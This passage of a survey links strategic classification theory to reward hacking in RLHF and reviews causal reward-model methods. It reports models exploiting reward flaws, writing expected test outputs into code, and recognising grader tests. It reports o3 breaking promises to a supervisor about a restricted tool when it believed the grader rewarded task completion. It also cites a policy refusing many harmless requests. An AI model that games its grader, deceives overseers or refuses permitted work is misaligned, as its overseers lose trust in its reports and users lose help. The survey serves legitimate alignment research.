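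American credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, although lenders commonly required that score for their best loans. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the cutoffs for a time, because teachers grading the exams moved students' scores to just above them. The teachers knew the rule and could set the score precisely. The jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely removed teachers' chance to adjust scores, even though students still had good reason to want to pass.

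Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model they call noisy response, in which each person best responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with errors that average to zero. A small change in the classifier then causes only a small change in the overall pattern of responses, and the most accurate cutoff is less extreme than it would be if everyone responded perfectly. They also prove that if even a small fraction of people don't respond at all while the rest respond perfectly, there may be no classifier that remains the best choice for the data its own use produces.

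The KL-penalized best response is smooth in a similar way. If the reward model scores a response slightly higher, the policy becomes slightly more likely to produce it, and there is no cutoff at which its behavior suddenly changes. In that respect, a policy is more like a crowd of applicants who respond imperfectly to a classifier than a single applicant who responds perfectly.

A policy's mistakes differ from those of the people in the noisy model, though. Those people err independently, so one person's error offsets another's, while a policy's errors come from a single training run and affect everything it writes. An exploit that never comes up in training goes unused, but one that does may appear in answers to millions of people. Two runs against the same reward model could therefore produce policies that behave quite differently, whereas two large groups of independent applicants would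 probably behave much alike overall.

### What the designer knows

In classical strategic classification, the designer has correct labels for past cases but has to estimate the cost of changing each feature. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a decision-maker using their model can estimate the cost function and the amount of noise by studying individuals, without deploying a classifier.

The designer of a reward model has the opposite problem. The designer chooses β and can compute the base policy's probability for any response, so they know the stated cost exactly, but they lack the label. Strategic empirical risk minimization checks each predicted response against a correct label, and a response that nobody has judged has none. A designer could calculate that the third response will make up 85% of the policy's output when 1/β is 4, and still not know that it is nonsense. Gao and colleagues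 could draw their curves only because they had defined one reward model as the truth.

The follower's interests also differ. In strategic classification, social burden matters because people bear it, as when parents pay for their own books. The KL penalty is a number in a calculation, and raising β takes nothing from anyone in the way that raising a cutoff does. The conflict between accuracy and burden that Milli and colleagues proved therefore has no obvious counterpart in RLHF. A designer can penalize movement away from the base policy as heavily as is useful, and the only drawback is that the policy also gives up some real improvements.

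Applicants are also separate people, so a trick that one family discovers spreads only if others hear of it. But a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an exploit that training reinforces on one kind of question can immediately carry over to others.

### Do policies come to model their grader?

The best-response formula can describe a policy that doesn't represent the reward model. Training can teach a model to pad its answers even if the model contains no information about who or what scores them, and the formula would describe the result equally well.

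A strategic agent changes its behavior when it learns that the rule has changed. Parents who buy books because a school counts them will stop when they read that it no longer does. A policy that has only learned a habit of padding its answers will keep padding them after its developers correct the reward model, until further training removes the habit. A policy that works out what its grader rewards, and acts on that, could change as soon as it had new information about the grader.

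Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this second kind of policy in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define a reward-seeking model as one that represents the grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, means exploiting flaws in the reward. A model that has learned to mark every difficult software test as "skip" is hacking its reward, but may be doing so out of a narrow habit. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

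Their method changes what a model believes about the grader and leaves the reward alone. They train two copies of a model on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the Python language) while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

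$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers it, users do not}) - \text{rate}(\text{users prefer it, grader does not})$$

where each rate is how often that copy writes list comprehensions. If the documents only brought list comprehensions to mind, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the users. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model may recognize that as a test. In the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they show GPT-5.5 doing so and submitting code in the style that users preferred.

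They applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training, more strongly in some than in others. The gaps for documents that set users against developers, or either against a fictional European law, changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly increased the model's sensitivity to the grader, not to authorities in general.

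A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete the task without that tool. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Early in training, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%.

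The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie for reward. It nearly stopped lying when documents led it to believe that honesty would score well, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. The early model broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

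To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each copy sided with the party it had been trained to please. Another version, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with the same kind of training changed much less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less thoroughly.

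The o3 results are fairly direct evidence that a policy can learn about a rule and change its behaviour to suit it without first being rewarded for the change, as applicants do in strategic classification theory. The evidence comes mostly from one training run, at stages before OpenAI would normally have added safety training. The grader in the documents was also an automated checker for tasks with verifiable answers, so the results do not establish whether models trained mainly on learned preference scores become as sensitive to their reward models.

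### Why training might favour reward-seeking

In the three-response example, a response becomes more common when it scores above the average. The same reasoning applies to any trait that responses share, such as length, politeness or thinking about the grader. As 1/β rises, a trait becomes more common in the best-response policy exactly when responses with it score higher on average than responses without it.

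*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to replace loose arguments about such traits with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

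A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose training covers 50 kinds of task, each with its own flaw in the scoring. A trick that exploits one flaw raises the score on only one kind of task, while reasoning about what the grader is likely to check could raise it on all 50. Training would therefore reinforce this reasoning far more often, even if it worked less well than the right trick on any single task. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that is rarer at the start needs more varied training to become dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

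High scores alone don't show which motivation produced them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting is one technique that might prevent them. Developers word the training instructions to ask for the behaviour that they end up rewarding, so a model that intends to follow its instructions can score nearly as well as one that seeks reward.

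The theory also assumes that each applicant has a single payoff that stays the same across decisions. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency whose strength depends on the situation, since a model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise finds that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code, but that this behaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

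## What separates gaming from real improvement?

A score can rise because people have become better at what it measures or because they have found a way to raise it without becoming better. An applicant who studies more is improving, while one who switches schools to gain a better class ranking is gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) uses these examples to distinguish research that treats every response as gaming from research that allows for improvement.

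Whether applicants game the score or improve changes which rule is best. In the earlier example, applicants with scores between 30 and 50 raised them to reach a cutoff of 50 but remained unqualified. If they instead gain the points by studying, and studying qualifies them, the cutoff of 50 makes no errors and 70% of applicants end up qualified instead of 50%. A cutoff of 70 also makes no errors, but nobody who starts below 50 can reach it, so none of them study and the qualified share stays at 50%.

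*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* contains a more general result for a single score. If the chance of being qualified rises with the score, regardless of how a person reached it, the most accurate cutoff is at least as high as the one that ignores people's responses and no higher than the one that treats every response as gaming.

### Changing a feature as an intervention

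*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses structural causal models to distinguish gaming from improvement. In these models, arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation computes each variable from its causes and its own random term. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value. The change passes along the arrows to that variable's effects, but not to its causes.

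A software company might screen applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get the job also become more skilled. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill, the extra contributions don't improve their skill. Past records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

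The improvement that a classifier *f* produces is the average change in the true label *Y*:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The first term is the counterfactual label these same people would have if they changed their features, given what their original features reveal about them. Miller and colleagues say that *f* incentivizes improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because *I*(*f*) is an average, it can be positive even when some people get worse, so they also define the same quantity for people who start with particular features.

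### A spurious feature can still produce improvement

One might expect a classifier to encourage improvement only if it uses causal features. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = Y + U_Z$$

The *U* terms are independent random noise. For example, let *X* be practice, *Y* programming ability and *Z* the score on a coding test. The employer rewards only the test score, so *f* = *z*. A higher test score does not make anyone a better programmer, so *Z* is a spurious feature.

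Applicants can change their practice by *a* and their test score by *b*, at a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1.25\,a^2 + 2k\,ab + 1.25\,b^2\right)$$

The cost matrix has 1.25 on the diagonal and *k* off it, where *k* describes how the two changes interact. If *k* is negative, raising both together costs less than the sum of raising each alone, perhaps because people who practise find the test easier to prepare for. If *k* is positive, raising both together costs more, perhaps because they take up the same hours.

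Take *k* = −0.75. An applicant chooses *a* and *b* to make *b* minus the cost as large as possible. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$1.25a - 0.75b = 0, \qquad -0.75a + 1.25b = 1$$

so *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 1.25. Ability rises by the same amount as practice, so *I*(*f*) = 0.75. The applicant gains 1.25 points at a cost of 0.625, a net gain of 0.625. Raising the test score alone would give a net gain of at most 0.4.

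With *k* = +0.75, the best response is *a* = −0.75 and *b* = 1.25. People practise less, and their ability falls by 0.75. The employer sees test scores rise by 1.25 in both cases, so it cannot tell from the scores alone whether ability rose or fell.

Whether people game or improve therefore depends on both the features a rule rewards and the effort needed to change them, so rewarding causal features doesn't guarantee improvement. Suppose a rule gives two points for each unit of knowledge and one for each unit of polish, but knowledge takes four times as much effort per unit. Polish then earns twice as many points for the same effort, and people work only on polish. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies linear rules of this kind. If the feature that adds the most to the score per unit of effort brings real improvement,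 the best rule is the one that correctly describes who is qualified. Finding a good rule is harder when that feature allows gaming. More generally, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) notes from earlier work that a designer can induce improvement only if some way of improving is a more efficient use of effort than every way of gaming.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

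Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure that always solved the incentive problem could also be used to discover which variables cause which. Given data and a cost function, such a procedure would return a classifier that produces improvement, or report that none exists.

Suppose open-source contributions and skill are directly linked, but we don't know which causes the other. Skill is the label, and people can change their contributions without effort but can't feasibly change anything else directly. If contributions cause skill, some classifier can raise skill by rewarding the right level of contributions, so a procedure for finding classifiers that improve the label must return one. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions doesn't affect skill, so the procedure must report failure. Repeating this test for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal model.

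Observational data generally cannot determine these causal directions. Anyone who reliably designs good incentives must therefore have causal knowledge from another source, even if they do not call it that.

The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that raises the average of its effect. This holds for a broad class of models in which each variable's noise is added on. It can fail, for example, when a cause is multiplied by a random factor that averages zero, because changing the cause then affects the spread of the outcomes but not their average.

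Miller and colleagues point out that the task is still possible, because only the usual obstacles to causal inference apply here. An experiment can supply the missing knowledge. For example, the software company could pay randomly chosen engineers to contribute to open-source projects, and later test whether they had become more skilled than the rest.

Some of the theory's assumptions about cost also depend on causal knowledge. Milli and colleagues assumed that becoming more likely to be qualified always takes effort and that becoming less likely takes none. When changing a feature can change the label, a cost function with this property reveals which features cause the label, because it is zero for exactly the changes that do not make a person more likely to be qualified. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a function from data requires working out the causal structure.

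### Two ways for the data to shift

Accuracy and improvement are separate goals. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, focus on accuracy, which can fall whether people's labels change for better or worse. They show that causal and spurious features create different problems once people respond to the classifier.

When a classifier uses only spurious features, people change their features without changing their labels, so the relationship between features and labels changes. If applicants game a cutoff of 50, nearly everyone who scores exactly 50 is an unqualified person who started below it. Collecting more of these scores cannot show which applicants would have scored 50 without gaming. A designer who has the original data and knows how people respond to the cutoff can still calculate what proportion would have.

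When a classifier uses only causal features, the chance that a person with given features is qualified can stay the same, while the number of people with those features changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it is easier to handle than a change in the chance itself. However, people may move to combinations of features that were rare in the original data, where the designer has little evidence about outcomes. Collecting fresh data helps.

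This result requires the causal features to be independent of the unobserved causes. Suppose motivated pupils read more, and would do better at school even without the reading. Pupils who start reading because a rule rewards it may not do as well as the earlier readers did, even if reading helps.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested several methods on the spam-review data that Hardt and colleagues had used, with simulated responses and an artificial function that could label any altered review. They designed one causal feature so that raising it helped up to a point and then did harm. A method that accounted for users' responses but assumed that labels stayed fixed encouraged users to raise this feature too much, which turned 7.2% of cases from positive to negative. Its estimated accuracy was 91.2%, but its actual accuracy was 84.0%. A method that also estimated how labels would change reached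 92.4%.

On credit card fraud data, the second method was 86.6% accurate, compared with 78.4% for the one that assumed fixed labels. It was more accurate partly because it induced changes that made its positive predictions correct, with 11.8% of cases changing from negative to positive. But users' average payoff after costs was −0.48, compared with +0.25 under an ordinary classifier that ignored their responses. Improving their labels can therefore leave people worse off.

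### When causal features are enough

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines when a classifier can safely ignore spurious features. In its model, an unobserved factor influences both the outcome and the spurious features, so those features help predict the outcome.

In one worked example, applicants have a causal feature that ranges evenly from −1 to 1, and half of them also have a hidden advantage. Those with the advantage are qualified if their causal feature is at least −0.5, and the others only if it is at least 0. Between −0.5 and 0, the causal feature alone doesn't determine who is qualified.

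If nobody adapts, a cutoff of 0 on this feature wrongly rejects 12.5% of applicants. Now suppose each applicant is willing to raise their feature value by up to 0.5. Everyone in the ambiguous zone moves up to 0, where they are qualified with or without the hidden advantage. Everyone below −0.5 does not move and is unqualified. The classifier makes no errors, and the qualified share rises from 62.5% to 75%.

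By contrast, the linear classifier that works best before anyone adapts also uses a spurious feature, and it wrongly accepts 16% of applicants once they respond. Applicants don't game the spurious feature in this example, because raising the causal one is the easier way to get in. The errors arise because the classifier is more lenient, which lets many applicants stop raising the causal feature before it reaches 0.

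Góis and colleagues prove that a causal classifier can reach zero error more generally, under two main conditions. The first is bounded ambiguity. Wherever the hidden factor could decide the outcome, a limited change in the causal features must be enough to guarantee a good outcome regardless of that factor. Raising the causal features (or lowering them, if that is the helpful direction) must also never make the outcome worse. The second condition is that everyone in the ambiguous zone values acceptance enough to make the change they need. Willingness to make larger changes does no harm, because people who start further from the cutoff and reach it also become qualified.

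With smaller budgets, some errors remain. In the example, a cutoff of 0 on the causal feature remains the best linear classifier down to a budget of one third, where it wrongly rejects about 4% of applicants. Below that budget, the best linear classifier also uses the spurious feature.

Often there is no safe zone, because luck and hidden factors matter at every level of the causal features. Dropping the spurious features then discards their information about the hidden factor. Góis and colleagues measure the resulting loss with a logarithmic penalty, like the one used to fit reward models, and prove that it is at most the entropy of the hidden factor. Entropy measures uncertainty and is one bit for a fair coin flip. A classifier that keeps the spurious features avoids some of this loss. But if the designer fitted it to data from before people adapted, its penalty has no upper limit, because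 people can change those features until the features predict something quite different.

The researchers checked these results on synthetic data with one causal and one spurious feature. As the budget grew, the most accurate linear classifier put less weight on the spurious feature and eventually none. They also tested classifiers chosen for one budget on people with a larger one. Classifiers that used only the causal feature stayed accurate, while those that used both made more errors. Using the spurious feature was a serious disadvantage when it was much easier to change than the causal one, but ignoring it was a slight disadvantage when the causal feature was much easier to change.

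The results were similar with loan applicants' real incomes and ages and artificial outcomes. All these experiments generated outcomes from the causal model that the theory assumes, so they support the mathematics but cannot show how often real decisions meet the conditions.

### Any edit to a response can be either

Text does not fit Hardt and colleagues' assumption that the correct decision stays the same when features change. Given a prompt and a standard of quality, the wording of a response determines how good it is, however the policy came to write it. Miller and colleagues describe a function that maps features to true quality in this way as the strongest possible causal model.

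The improvement from training against a reward model is then the average true quality afterwards minus the average before. In the earlier example with three possible responses, training raised average true quality by 0.30 when 1/β was 2 but lowered it by 0.36 when 1/β was 4. Both cases used the same reward model and differed only in the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

If an answer's wording fully determines its quality, a perfect judge of the whole text would not need spurious features. They matter because a reward model judges imperfectly and relies on rough signs such as length. Among answers that nobody wrote to please a reward model, longer ones tend to be more thorough, because people with more to say write more. Useful content then corresponds to the hidden factor in Góis and colleagues' model, since it affects both length and quality. A policy can lengthen an answer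 to raise its score without adding useful content. But unlike an applicant's hidden advantage, the content is on the page, and a careful enough reader can check it.

Designers can also experiment on text in ways that would be impractical with applicants. They can change one feature of a response, leave the rest alone, and ask people which version is better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues) did this with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's views, and vagueness. The study collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

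The results differed from the correlations in existing data. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two responses contained it. Jargon correlated less with people's choices when the researchers added it and tried to keep everything else the same. In contrast, people had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time in the training data, and the correlation was higher when only the formatting changed. The researchers suggest that a feature may be more noticeable when it is the only difference.

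In such experiments, it is hard to change length alone. The study's example of a wordier answer about exercise also mentions jogging and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, which some readers would want to know. The judgements also measure preference, which may differ from true quality. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), raters and reward models favour bold text, links and emojis too. Whether adding these counts as improvement depends on what the designer wants from a response.

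### Length, citations, confidence and reasoning

The table sorts four common changes by their effect on quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the first, so the classification of the other three is based on argument.

| Change | Improvement if | Gaming if |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | It adds detail the reader needs | It repeats or pads |
| More citations | The sources exist and support the claims | The sources are invented or irrelevant |
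| More confident tone | The evidence justified more confidence all along | The evidence is as weak as before |
| More reasoning | The steps are correct and fix or explain the answer | The steps only look rigorous |

Length is the clearest mixed case. Someone who asks how much of a painkiller to take needs the dose and the daily maximum, but not the history of the drug. Added length may therefore help at first and then do harm, like the feature that Horowitz and Rosenfeld built into their spam experiment. A single edit can also do both if it adds one necessary warning and three sentences of filler. The edit improves the answer overall, but the filler may account for most of the gain in score.

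Citations improve an answer when they let the reader check it. A language model can write invented references as easily as real ones, and a judge who doesn't check them may reward both equally.

A confident tone is close to purely spurious, since it adds no evidence. It can also make an answer less accurate, as when "probably" is changed to "certainly" for a claim that has a 60% chance of being true. But removing unnecessary hedges from a well-supported claim is an improvement, because it tells the reader how far to trust the claim.

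Correct reasoning is the closest of the four to a purely causal feature, at least for questions that have a right answer. But a reward model has to infer correctness from the text, and may respond to signs of it such as numbered steps or technical terms. A policy can then raise its score by imitating those signs. Some reward models use causal methods intended to separate a quality from its usual signs.

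The penalty for each change also matters. Suppose the base policy gives a correct derivation 0.1% of the time, a padded wrong answer 10% of the time, and a plain wrong answer otherwise. The reward model scores these 3, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best-response policy gives the correct derivation 1.7% of the time and the padded answer 23% of the time. With β = 0.25, the correct derivation rises to 96% and the padded answer falls to 3%. A weaker penalty leads to improvement in this case because the reward model gives its highest score to the correct answer, whereas in the earlier example it gave its highest score to nonsense.

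## Do reward models built on causal features resist exploitation?

Since 2024, several research groups have tried to build reward models that give credit mainly for causal features. Most of these models are less sensitive to length and stock phrases than ordinary reward models, but few groups trained a policy against them hard enough to test whether that protection lasts. Each method also relies on a person or another model to label features as causal.

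### Changing the training pairs

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used 700,000 preference pairs. The preferred answer was the longer one in around 60% of them, so a reward model could get that share right by always choosing the longer answer. *RRM* distinguishes signals that depend on the prompt, such as whether the answer meets the request, from artifacts that do not, such as length or bold text.

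Ordinary preference data cannot always separate quality from artifacts, because an artifact that always accompanies quality explains the raters' choices equally well. Liu and colleagues therefore add new pairs to the data. For each prompt, they combine its own two responses with four from two other prompts. They label an on-topic response as better than an off-topic one, even if raters rejected the on-topic response in its original pair, and they label two off-topic responses as a tie. This produces 14 new pairs for each original one. For a question about gardening, a short answer about gardening now beats a long, polished answer about tax law, so polish alone is less predictive of which response is preferred.

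Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it with and without the new pairs. The new pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses, the new pairs cut the average length of the chosen response from 2,992 characters to 1,770. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 41% to 63%.

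The labels still allow a reward model to check whether an answer is on topic and then score on-topic answers by length. That rule would fit the new pairs perfectly and the original pairs as well as length alone does. Because nearly every response that a policy writes is on topic, the reward model would still score nearly all of them by length. The shorter responses suggest that the reward model did not simply learn this rule. The method also does not treat flattery that echoes the user's opinion as an artifact, because such flattery depends on the prompt.

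Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, go further and edit the answers themselves. Their method, CROME, uses a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible, and the better of the two versions is labeled as preferred.

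Such edits have side effects, since a clearer answer may also be longer. CROME therefore also shows the reward model both versions under an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and labels them a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalty for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This is smallest when Δ is zero, so training discourages the reward model from giving credit for the leftover difference in length.

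With a Gemma-2-9B base and the public UltraFeedback dataset, CROME scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for the RRM method and 81.2% for ordinary training. Srivastava and colleagues also tested changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, and CROME was the most accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower on the altered text than on RewardBench, only a slightly smaller drop than RRM's 21.5%.

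### Restricting what the score can use

Another approach changes the reward model's internal structure. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from all of them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this information into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and only the causal part affects the score.

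CausalRM divides the original representation into a causal part and a non-causal part. The causal part must predict which answer raters chose. A small adversary network learns to make the same prediction from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make the adversary fail. Training also penalizes both parts for the amount of information they carry, but another network must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two together.

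This method sorts information by whether it predicts raters' choices rather than whether it causes quality. If raters favour long answers, length helps predict their choices. The adversary then removes length from the non-causal part, and training to predict choices adds it to the part that sets the score.

CausalRM did better in tests than this argument implies. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones, then tested on data where the phrase carried no information. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. On maths solutions, the ordinary reward model tended to score long answers lower, the opposite of the usual bias, but CausalRM's scores barely varied with length.

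Another test used correct maths solutions in which only the final answer had been changed to a wrong one. CausalRM scored the altered solution lower in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model. That is a clear improvement on a feature that certainly matters, but in about one case in seven CausalRM did not lower the score for a wrong answer.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the intent behind a prompt from everything else that shapes a response. Its method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from a response. The decoder receives four responses to each prompt from different sources. Features shared by the responses are more likely to reflect the prompt's intent, while each writer's habits tend to cancel out.

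The decoder's squared error, *s*, is low when a response closely reflects its prompt. CARP adds this error to the usual preference formula:

$$-\ln \sigma\big((r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + k\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here *k* sets the strength of the adjustment. If the chosen response reflects the prompt better, the second difference is negative, so the reward model has to widen the score gap to fit the rater's choice. In the idealized case, the learned score equals the ordinary score minus *k* times *s*.

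The decoder preferred original answers to longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at telling the answers raters had chosen from those they had rejected. It seems to measure whether an answer sticks to the question, which is only one part of quality. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour answers that are on topic but false. It can also penalize a proper refusal, because refusing departs from what a harmful prompt asks for.

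On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, CARP raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, but accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. When Lu and colleagues compared long and short versions of the same answers, the ordinary reward model's preferences split about 75 to 25, while CARP's split almost evenly.

### Removing exploited features afterwards

A designer can look for bad features in a finished model instead of preventing them. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One such model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

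They use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as many features of which only a few are active at once. People label the steps that are wrong but score highly, and a statistical test finds the features whose activity differs most between these steps and the rest. Song and colleagues then recompute each step's score with a suspect feature set to each of its typical values, *z*, and average the results:

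$$\text{adjusted score} = \sum_z \text{score}(\text{step}, z)\, P(z)$$

Each weight *P*(*z*) is how often the value *z* occurs across all steps, so a step no longer gains from having an unusual amount of the feature. When a search procedure used the adjusted scores to choose among partial solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (school problems). The adjustment lowered the scores of the wrong but high-scoring steps by only about 0.04 on average, so many of them probably still scored well.

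In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a trained policy to estimate the reward that shaped it. The best-response formula gives the policy that a reward produces, so it can also be inverted to recover the reward from the policy. Responses that became more probable during training must have scored well. They train a network to pick out one response by the trained policy from among four by the base policy, and the score it learns approximates the reward. In tests with a known reward model, the rank correlation between the learned score and that model's reward was between 0.81 and 0.89.

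A sparse autoencoder then breaks the recovered score into features. Given 100 to 500 examples of known exploits, the method flags features that contribute far more than usual to the score on those examples. For a policy that padded its answers, it flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty on the flagged features. In one experiment, the gap between the reward model's score and that of a second reward model, which they treated as the truth, shrank from 1.86 to 0.41. In another, the policy's refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. But the method recovers the reward from what the policy learned to do, so it cannot find flaws in the reward model that training never reached.

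### How hard did anyone push?

The evidence is much stronger for accuracy on fixed test pairs than for resistance to a policy that keeps searching for exploits.

| Study | Strongest optimization against the new scores | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Best of 64, and a policy trained on a fixed set of pairs | AI judge |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Best of 32 | AI judge |
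| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, one pass through the data | Correct maths answers, AI judge for dialogue |
| Lu and colleagues | Best of 8 | AI judge |
| Song and colleagues | Search keeping four partial solutions | Correct maths answers |
| Beigi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, starting from the exploiting policy | Second reward model |

Choosing the best of *n* responses moves the policy away from the base policy by a KL divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.2 for the best of 8 and 3.2 for the best of 64. Gao and colleagues, who measured how quality rises and then falls as optimization increases, went up to *n* = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. A reward model that resists exploitation at 3.2 might still fail well before 10.

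Liu and colleagues' policy training was also a mild test of the new reward model. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without using a separate reward model during training. They used the new reward model only once, to choose the pairs from the original Gemma model's responses. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 33% to 52%, but the reward model never scored the policy's new responses during training, so training could not reinforce new exploits.

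The maths experiment by Yang and colleagues is the most informative because the policy could do that, and because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste. They began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 66.9% of the problems. Training against an ordinary reward model raised this to 67.8%, and training against CausalRM raised it to 74.0%. As training went on, accuracy declined to varying degrees with the rival reward models but kept moving in step with the reward score with CausalRM.

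The comparison also included InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the reward model without dividing it in two. InfoRM was right on 66.1% of test pairs, close to the ordinary model's 67.9%, and was considerably more robust to the planted phrase. But the policy trained against it solved only 48.0% of the problems, because it often produced truncated solutions with no final answer. The accuracy figures and the test with the planted phrase had not shown this problem.

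CausalRM's success on maths was shown over only one pass through the training data, so it is unclear how long it would last. Designers also need a learned reward model least in maths. On dialogue, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 55% of comparisons and the policy trained on an ordinary reward model in 12%, with the rest tied. Two other AI judges also favoured the CausalRM policy, but all three may share preferences that people would not endorse.

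### Who decides what is causal?

Miller and colleagues proved that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge, which observational data generally cannot supply. Preference pairs are observational data, so these methods have to get that knowledge elsewhere. Liu and colleagues assume that anything independent of the prompt is irrelevant. Lu and colleagues assume that what several answers to a prompt have in common is the prompt's intent. Song and colleagues, like Beigi and colleagues, start with examples that someone has already recognized as exploits, so their methods can help only with known problems.

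Yang and colleagues prove that their causal part can be recovered, up to a relabelling. The proof requires a representation that does not depend on the setting, and data from settings where the spurious features behave differently but the causes of quality stay the same. CausalRM's training objective does not compare settings, so the theorem gives conditions under which the method would work but does not show that ordinary preference data meet them.

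CROME relies on a language model to decide which features are causal, so the reward model can learn that model's mistakes. Suppose the language model treats a confident tone as clarity. When prompted to make an answer clearer, it removes the word "probably" from an uncertain claim, and the edited answer is labeled as the better one. The reward model is then trained on many pairs that differ mainly in confidence, with the more confident answer preferred.

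CROME also drops edited pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right, to save training effort. If that model shares the judge's bias towards confident answers, it agrees with the judge's wrong label and CROME drops the pair, leaving the error uncorrected. If it doesn't share the bias, the pair stays and trains the reward model to make the same error. Where the two disagree, training therefore moves the reward model towards the judge, whichever of them is right.

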